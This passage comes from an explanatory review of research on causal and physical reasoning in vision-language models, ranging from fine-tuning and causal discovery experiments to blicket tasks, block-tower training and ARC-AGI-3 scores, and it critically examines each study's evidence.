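Qwen-VL-Chat's gap narrowed considerably, and LLaVA-CoT's chains improved but remained poor. MiniGPT-4 got much worse at chains, while its prose score in the text-only condition rose from 6.68 to 7.78. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* concludes that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing ability to build causal structures but cannot create one.

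A control experiment makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers retrained MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-NeXT on the same questions without the chains. MiniGPT-4 then scored 0.53, against 0.54 with the chains, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 7.29, against 7.28. Training on 30,000 examples of arrow chains should at least teach a model to write arrows, even if the causal content stays poor. The chains made no measurable difference, which suggests that this training setup barely taught the format. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether models can learn causal structure.

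### Rewarding correct links

Zhang and colleagues got much larger improvements with a more elaborate method. Their model, CauSight, started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned to list every causal link in a photograph, with a box drawn around each object. The training had three steps:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, explored many reasoning paths for each of 6,000 photographs. It repeatedly chose a region, identified objects there and decided which affected which.
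2. The researchers kept the 3,631 paths that found more true links than a direct answer did, and trained the smaller model to imitate them.
3. The smaller model then practised on 7,447 other photographs by reinforcement learning, in which it received a reward for finding true links, avoiding false ones and keeping to the format.

On 700 test photographs from two collections, average recall rose from 3.8% to 31.2%, and precision from 7.3% to 45.5%. GPT-4.1 had a recall of 10.2%. The small model reached a recall of only 11.7% when trained directly on the annotators' graphs. CauSight's recall was still 28.1% on the half of the test photographs that came from a collection it had not trained on.

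These percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. A link counts only if the boxes around both objects closely match the annotators' boxes. A correct link between a table and the plate it supports gets no credit if the model draws the table's box too small.

To estimate the effect of this, Zhang and colleagues calculated the best recall each model could have reached with the objects it had located correctly. On the photographs from the first collection, GPT-4.1 found 16.5% of the links and could have found at most 23.0%. For CauSight the figures were 34.2% and 37.2%, and for the untrained model 4.7% and 5.7%. Most of the missed links therefore involved at least one object that the model had not located correctly, and most of CauSight's improvement over the untrained model came from locating more objects correctly.

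Locating objects and judging causes partly overlap here, because the models list only the objects they include in a causal link. If a model draws no box for the table, it may have failed to identify the support relation rather than the table. Still, the results show only that CauSight is about three times as good as GPT-4.1 at this combined task, under a definition of "cause" that CauSight was trained on with thousands of photographs, so they don't establish that its causal understanding is three times as good.

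### Answering "what if" without describing what happened

A model may answer questions about changes accurately without having perceived the scene. *CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) tested this with 16,384 simulated clips of a single ball on a pool table. A physics engine produced the clips, so the correct answers come from equations, as they do for the pendulum.

Cui trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-4B only to describe clips, such as whether the ball hit a wall, and another only to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the ball had started faster. In theory, training on counterfactual questions should teach both skills, because answering them requires working out how the ball actually moved before calculating how it would have moved at another speed.

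| Training | Counterfactual questions correct | Descriptive questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 25% |
| None | about 27% | about 38% |
| Descriptive questions only | 38% | 84% |
| Counterfactual questions only | 70% | 45% |

The copy trained on counterfactuals scored 70% on counterfactual questions but only 45% on describing the clips, seven points above the untrained model. In one example, it correctly predicted the path the ball would take if its velocity were reversed, but reported a wall collision that did not occur in the clip. The other copy's score of 84% shows that a model of this size can learn to describe the clips.

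Cui calls the counterfactual copy a "blind simulator" and suggests that it learned rules connecting the wording of a change to its outcome and made little use of the video. The scores are consistent with this, but the copy might instead have used the video in a way that didn't help with an unfamiliar type of question. Testing the copy without the video would distinguish the two explanations, because a blind simulator would still score close to 70%.

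A model can give a correct causal answer but describe the evidence incorrectly, or the reverse, so a test that scores only one can miss a failure in the other. The training may also have made the shortcut easier, because it showed the model the original shot and described the altered one in text, but never let the model change a shot and observe the result.

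## Learning from many interventions

In CausalVLBench, a VLM sees one pair of before-and-after images and cannot influence what changes. Causal discovery algorithms usually get far more evidence, often thousands of images, and some choose the interventions themselves. In newer experiments, VLMs have also acted on a scene and received feedback.

### Tables of exact values

Causal discovery is simplest without pictures. For the 19 scenes they used to compare familiar physics with invented rules, Liu and colleagues also provide tables with the exact value of every variable in 10,000 samples per scene. They ran seven established causal discovery algorithms and Causal Copilot, an agent built on a language model, on these tables.

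The algorithms search for a causal graph that explains the patterns in the table. One of them, PC, tests whether two variables are still related after accounting for others. In the spring scene, the block's weight and the spring's stiffness are unrelated, but both are related to the stretch. This is a v-structure, so PC can in principle find the direction of both arrows without interventions.

F1 scores varied between algorithms but generally fell as the number of variables rose from two to five, in both physical and hypothetical scenes. One reason is that scenes with more variables have many more possible causal graphs. Excluding graphs with loops, there are three for two variables, 25 for three, 543 for four and 29,281 for five.

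The tables have 10,000 rows each, but exact relationships between variables also limit what an algorithm can learn from them. In the scene where the cube's volume is always 1.5 times the ball's, every row fits both causal directions. In the pendulum table, shadow length and position are exact functions of the pendulum and the lamp. Once those two are fixed, the shadow cannot vary, so no variation is left for testing whether its length and position are still related. A low score on such tables doesn't show that the algorithm would fail with better data.

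### Changing a variable and redrawing the picture

Liu and colleagues also tested four methods for causal representation learning: CausalVAE, DEAR, ICM-VAE and CDG-VAE. Each compresses a picture into a small set of numbers that should correspond to the causal variables, and can turn the numbers back into a picture. They tested each method by changing the numbers for one variable and looking at the redrawn scene.

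The redrawn scenes mostly changed in the right direction. Reducing the block's weight shortened the stretch of the spring, while changing the stretch directly did not change the block. On the seesaw, changing the turning force on the left reversed the tilt, but changing the tilt had no effect on the forces. Some pictures were distorted, and the methods did not fully separate the variables.

This is weak evidence that the methods discovered any causal links. Liu and colleagues judged them from example pictures and did not calculate scores. Many of the methods also need at least part of the causal graph as input, so the researchers considered it unfair to score them on finding it. If a method is given the arrow from weight to stretch, redrawing the spring correctly shows only that it can apply that arrow.

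### Photographs of a real device

All of these pictures are computer-generated. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three representation-learning methods on a real device called the light tunnel. It is one of two Causal Chambers, devices with known causal links that Gamella and other colleagues built for testing algorithms.

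The light tunnel is a long box with a lamp at one end. The lamp's light passes through two polarisers, filters on rotating frames, before it reaches a camera. A computer controls five settings: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Sensors along the way measure light intensity, the lamp's electrical current and the two angles.

The optics are simple. The polarisers scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

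cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. Ignoring the leak, turning one filter by 45 degrees halves the brightness, and turning it by 90 degrees makes the picture dark.

The five settings physically affect the photograph, but the links among the settings are artificial, because Gamella and colleagues designed a causal graph over them and had the computer choose their values according to it. The study therefore tests whether a method can recover causal variables from real photographs, but not whether the assumptions that methods make about the causal graph hold in nature.

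For each method, the researchers repeated the experiment with simulated data. A small neural network, trained on real photographs, generated an image for each combination of settings, and equations supplied the sensor readings. The same settings always produced the same image, without the random noise of a real camera.

The table gives results for two of the methods. One is a contrastive method that compares images from before and after interventions. The other is CITRIS, which uses a sequence of images and is given the intervention target at every step.

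| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, correlation with the true settings | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, SHD of the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, match with the correct setting | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, strongest match with a wrong setting | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method used 60,000 images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each of the five settings. It recovered the settings fairly well from the simulated images but mostly failed on the real ones, where five runs from different random starting points produced very different causal graphs.

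Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The contrastive method assumes that each combination of settings produces exactly one image, but the real LEDs flicker about 2,000 times a second and the camera also adds noise. The simulated control supports this explanation because it kept the settings and removed the noise, although the small network's images may also have lost other details of the photographs.

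CITRIS failed on both kinds of image, so noise cannot be the main reason. The third method, which looks for causes that two sets of measurements share, had a similar problem. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera and the light sensors, but not a polariser's angle from the camera and the angle sensor, even though the sensor's reading is almost a copy of the angle. The part of the model that processed the photographs had not picked up the angle.

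The photographs contain that information, since a network with the same architecture learned to read both angles when trained with the correct values as labels. Gamella and colleagues also reproduced the methods' original results on their original data and tried many training settings, which makes a simple software error less likely. They conclude that the two failures probably result from both wrong assumptions and difficulties in training.

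The contrastive result is a reason for caution about all three CausalVLBench scenes, which are also computer-generated. However, a VLM has one advantage over these methods because the prompt names the variables. Much of the difficulty in the light tunnel was working out which variables a picture depends on, such as two angles and three brightnesses.

### Finding a graph by experiment

Ding and colleagues removed that difficulty by telling their system what the variables are, and then let it experiment. Their main test scene has seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp. The true causal graph is a chain, so each variable directly affects only the next. The system works as follows:

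1. A neural network learns from labelled images to turn a picture into seven numbers, one per variable.
2. The system sets each variable in turn to known values and compares them with the network's readings, using 896 images in total. It then fits a curve that corrects the readings.
3. A version of PC analyses the readings from 6,000 ordinary images and works out which pairs of variables a direct link joins. A chain has no v-structures, so the directions of all six links remain open.
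4. The system picks the variable with the most undirected links and sets it to random values in a batch of 1,800 new images.
5. It uses the responses to give the links a direction, rejects any arrow that would create a loop, and works out which other directions follow.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until every link has a direction or the budget runs out.
7. It fits an equation for each variable from its direct causes, which it can use to predict the result of a new intervention and draw the picture.

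The correction curve in the second step has the form

corrected reading = g·z + b + Σ wₗ tanh(z − κₗ), with g > Σ |wₗ|

where z is the original reading. The tanh terms allow the curve to bend in five places. The condition on g keeps it rising everywhere, so that the system can also convert a corrected value back into the network's own units to draw a picture. On the domino scene, a straight line without the bends did about as well. The error in predicted effects was 4.8 (in thousandths) with the line and 5.0 with the curve for ordinary interventions, and 6.7 and 6.5 for larger ones.

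In the fifth step, the system checks how strongly the readings of two linked variables correlate when it sets each of them. It draws an arrow from domino 1 to domino 2 if the correlation is above 0.15 when it sets domino 1 and below 0.15 when it sets domino 2, and the two correlations differ by at least 0.05. When it has intervened on only one of the two, it takes a weak response to mean that the arrow points the other way. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this can get the direction wrong.

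The interventions settled the directions of the links, which additional ordinary images did not do. Choosing the targets by the rule in the fourth step did not help. A fixed order of targets needed 1,800 images in each of three runs, whereas the rule needed 3,600 in two of them.

The shape of the graph helps explain why. If setting the pusher moves domino 1, every later arrow must point the same way, because any other pattern would contain a v-structure. One intervention at the start of the chain is therefore enough to orient every link. But the pusher has only one undirected link, and the rule ranks variables with two higher. In one run it selected the second variable in the chain before the first.

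The fixed threshold of 0.15 was also fragile. With the same trained network but two other random batches of images, the correlation in the wrong direction was just above it, at 0.153 and 0.152, so the system left that link undirected until it had used up its budget of 10,800 images. In another eight runs, a stricter statistical criterion recovered the whole graph every time, while the fixed threshold did so four times. Ding and colleagues had used the true graphs from eight earlier runs to select that criterion.

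### Scores on eight scenes

Ding and colleagues compared their system with CausalVAE and with ILCM, which Brehmer and colleagues used to recover all five arrows in Causal Circuit. The table gives each method's SHD, where lower is better. For four scenes, it also gives the SHD of a graph with no arrows, counted from the causal graphs that Ding and colleagues print for scenes with the same names.

| Scene | No arrows | Calibrated system | CausalVAE | ILCM |
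|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, moved by equations | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot arm picking up an object | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Balance beam | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Gears | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Dominoes, simulated contact | – | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Spring, from Liu and colleagues | – | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Seesaw, from Liu and colleagues | – | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CausalWorld, a robot simulation | – | 4 | 11 | 16 |

The calibrated system had the lowest SHD in six of the eight scenes. On the balance beam and the gears, it did worse than both ILCM and an empty graph. ILCM's score equals that of an empty graph in all four scenes where we can check, so it probably found few or no arrows there, much like the VLMs that always answered No.

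Those two scores contrast with separate runs in which the system recovered the balance beam's graph in seven of eight runs and the gears' graph in all eight. In the gears scene, a drive turns two gears and a pointer, and a lamp responds to both the pointer and a target dial. Ordinary images left the directions of three links undetermined, and one round of interventions resolved them all. Ding and colleagues used different configurations for these runs and warn against combining the results, so the table is a poor guide to the system's best performance.

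The spring scores are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues' spring has only three variables, too few for nine errors, so the scored graph must have had more variables. Ding and colleagues do not report which ones it included.

In most of these scenes, equations determine the causal links and the program only draws the result, so the robot arm in the pictures does not push anything. But in CausalWorld and the second domino scene, a physics simulation determines what happens. The system recovered the graph of the four simulated dominoes without errors but had an SHD of 4 on CausalWorld.

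Even in the best case, the system had much more help than a VLM gets in CausalVLBench. It had labelled training images, thousands of interventions, and the target and new value of each intervention. Its success shows that a causal graph can be recovered from pixels under those conditions. A VLM's failure with one unlabelled pair therefore doesn't indicate that it would fail with comparable evidence.

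### Blickets

An experimenter who can intervene also has to choose which interventions to try. Psychologists study this choice with a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in *Detecting Blickets* (2000), in which children as young as two sometimes sorted objects by their effect on the box rather than by colour or shape.

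Putting an object on the box is an intervention, and we can learn a lot from a few well-chosen ones. Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and the box follows one of two rules. It lights up when at least one blicket is on it under the "or" rule, and when at least two are on it under the "and" rule. If the box can light up at all, there are 11 possibilities: seven sets of blickets under "or" and four under "and".

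Now A alone does nothing, which leaves seven possibilities. A and B together light the box, which leaves four. B alone does nothing, so the rule must be "and", with A and B both blickets. Trying A with C then shows whether C is also a blicket. Someone who tried only one object at a time would never see the box light up and might conclude that there were no blickets.

*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy et al., 2022) describes a computer version of this problem built for both children and learning algorithms. The children explored quite differently from an algorithm designed to gain as much information as possible from each test.

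In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen and colleagues found that language models reliably inferred the "or" rule but had trouble with the "and" rule, even when the evidence for it was equally strong. Adults show a similar bias, while young children are more open to the "and" rule. The models did better when the researchers had them list possible rules and explicitly eliminate those the evidence contradicted. This suggests that the difficulty came at least partly from how the models used their evidence, and that prior expectations can affect inferences even about an invented device.

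### Building towers by trial and error

Perhaps VLMs reason poorly about physical scenes because they have learned about the world only from text and pictures. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with pictures of block towers in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on four tasks, each with 10,000 images:

- judging whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable
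- giving a number that moves the top block sideways to the centre
- giving a number that slides a block on the floor to the centre
- giving two numbers that lift the floor block onto the tower

In the interactive version, the model tried 16 answers for each image and received a reward for each answer. For the moving tasks, the reward rose to 20 as the block approached the best position. In the comparison version, the model learned to reproduce correct answers it was given.

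Both versions scored almost perfectly on the task they were trained on, except that the interactive one did somewhat worse at lifting blocks. Their scores on related tasks were much more uneven, as the table shows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Perfect score | Trial and error | Correct answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring the top block | Same task | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centring the top block | Sliding a floor block | 20 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
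| Centring the top block | Judging stability | 1 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Lifting a floor block | Same task | 20 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Lifting a floor block | Sliding a floor block | 20 | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Centring a top block and sliding a floor block are nearly the same task, because both require the horizontal distance to the centre and differ only in the range of distances. A model that had learned how distance in the picture relates to the number in the answer should have managed both, but neither version did.

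Interaction had no consistent advantage. It appears to have helped with the step from centring blocks to judging stability, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for both versions, while its table gives 0.79 and 0.62. Interaction did worse on the step from lifting to sliding, partly because the model kept giving two numbers when the task required one. If only correctly formatted answers are counted, its score on that step rises from 5.4 to 12.8, still below the other version's 19.3.

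On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the versions trained to judge stability were right 60% and 59% of the time, below the human average. Larger models did not generalise reliably either.

The models' internal activations suggest that vision was not the problem. Even before the extra training, a simple linear classifier could tell from these activations whether a tower was stable and how far the top block was from the centre. But the models did not use this information in new tasks. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that the training taught task-specific shortcuts. They also point out that a few pixels along the centre line are enough to judge these towers, so the classifier's success doesn't require any understanding of balance.

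The "interaction" in this study was also much more limited than a child's play with blocks. The model gave one answer, got one number back and never saw the tower stand or fall. In a follow-up, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing a third, but it had not chosen the first two itself. It learned this task well too, but then failed on the single-image version. The study is good evidence that rewards on one narrow task do not produce general physical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about a model that could run its own experiments on many kinds of scene.

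### Solving a puzzle without predicting the result

In the puzzles in *Acting Without Knowing* (Allen, 2026), a model places a tool in a simulated scene to change how the objects move, watches the result and tries again. Allen also had the models predict the effects of the actions they proposed, and of new actions, on the same puzzles.

The models sometimes solved the puzzles but often mispredicted the consequences of their successful actions. Compared with people, they also transferred what they learned to new actions only partly and inconsistently. The models differed in how closely their success at the puzzles matched the accuracy of their predictions.

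This is possible because a model can use feedback instead of prediction. Suppose a ball has to reach a bucket and the first attempt sends it too far left. The model can move the tool slightly right and try again until the ball goes in. It only needs to know roughly which way to correct, whereas predicting where the ball will stop requires knowing the effect of the tool's exact position. Cui's pool-table model similarly lacked one of two abilities that one would expect to go together, since it answered questions about altered shots but could not describe the original ones.

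A correct prediction would not identify a direct cause either, because someone could predict from experience that a tool in a certain place gets the ball into the bucket without knowing which collisions happen in between.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Models' results have changed fastest on ARC-AGI-3, another interactive test. It puts a model into small game-like environments with no stated rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The model has to act, observe what changes and work out both what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Leaderboard* contrasts ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's two earlier tests, which measured "passive" intelligence on fixed puzzles.

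When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its report *ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives the percentage scores of two later OpenAI models.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

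The figures for GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In another post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

The setup is the software that connects the model to the environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup, in which the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the adapted setup, which is specific to OpenAI's models, raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. That title overstates the setup's role, since 62.7% on the standard setup is already a large rise from under 1%. But the difference shows that a low score can reflect how researchers connected a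 model to a task as well as what the model can do.

Scores have risen quickly and depend on the setup, so older results are a poor basis for predicting how GPT-6.2 Astra would do. The nine models in CausalVLBench date from 2023 to early 2025, and their near-chance results at finding intervention targets are accurate for those models under those prompts. The same caution applies to the tower study, whose models have at most 32 billion parameters.

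ARC-AGI-3 also has an advantage over the pendulum as a test of learning from evidence, because its designers invented the rules and a model cannot answer from remembered physics. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example from ARC Prize in which GPT-6 Astra recorded the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms, and which control performed which operation. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment that it had seen. Marcus, a longtime advocate of such models, was impressed but asked how robust the ability is.

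Still, the score does not measure whether a model can identify direct causal links. It depends on completing levels, which usually requires knowing only what an action eventually leads to. For example, if a switch turns a wheel and the wheel opens a gate, a player can win by learning that the switch opens the gate, without knowing whether the wheel is part of the mechanism or merely turns at the same time. The difference would matter only if something held the wheel still.

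The environments could support a causal test because the rules of the program that runs them could supply the answer key. After a model had explored an environment, a researcher could list the variables and ask the model which ones directly change which others. The researcher could then hold one part fixed and ask what each control would do. The model's record of its actions would show whether it had collected enough evidence to answer.
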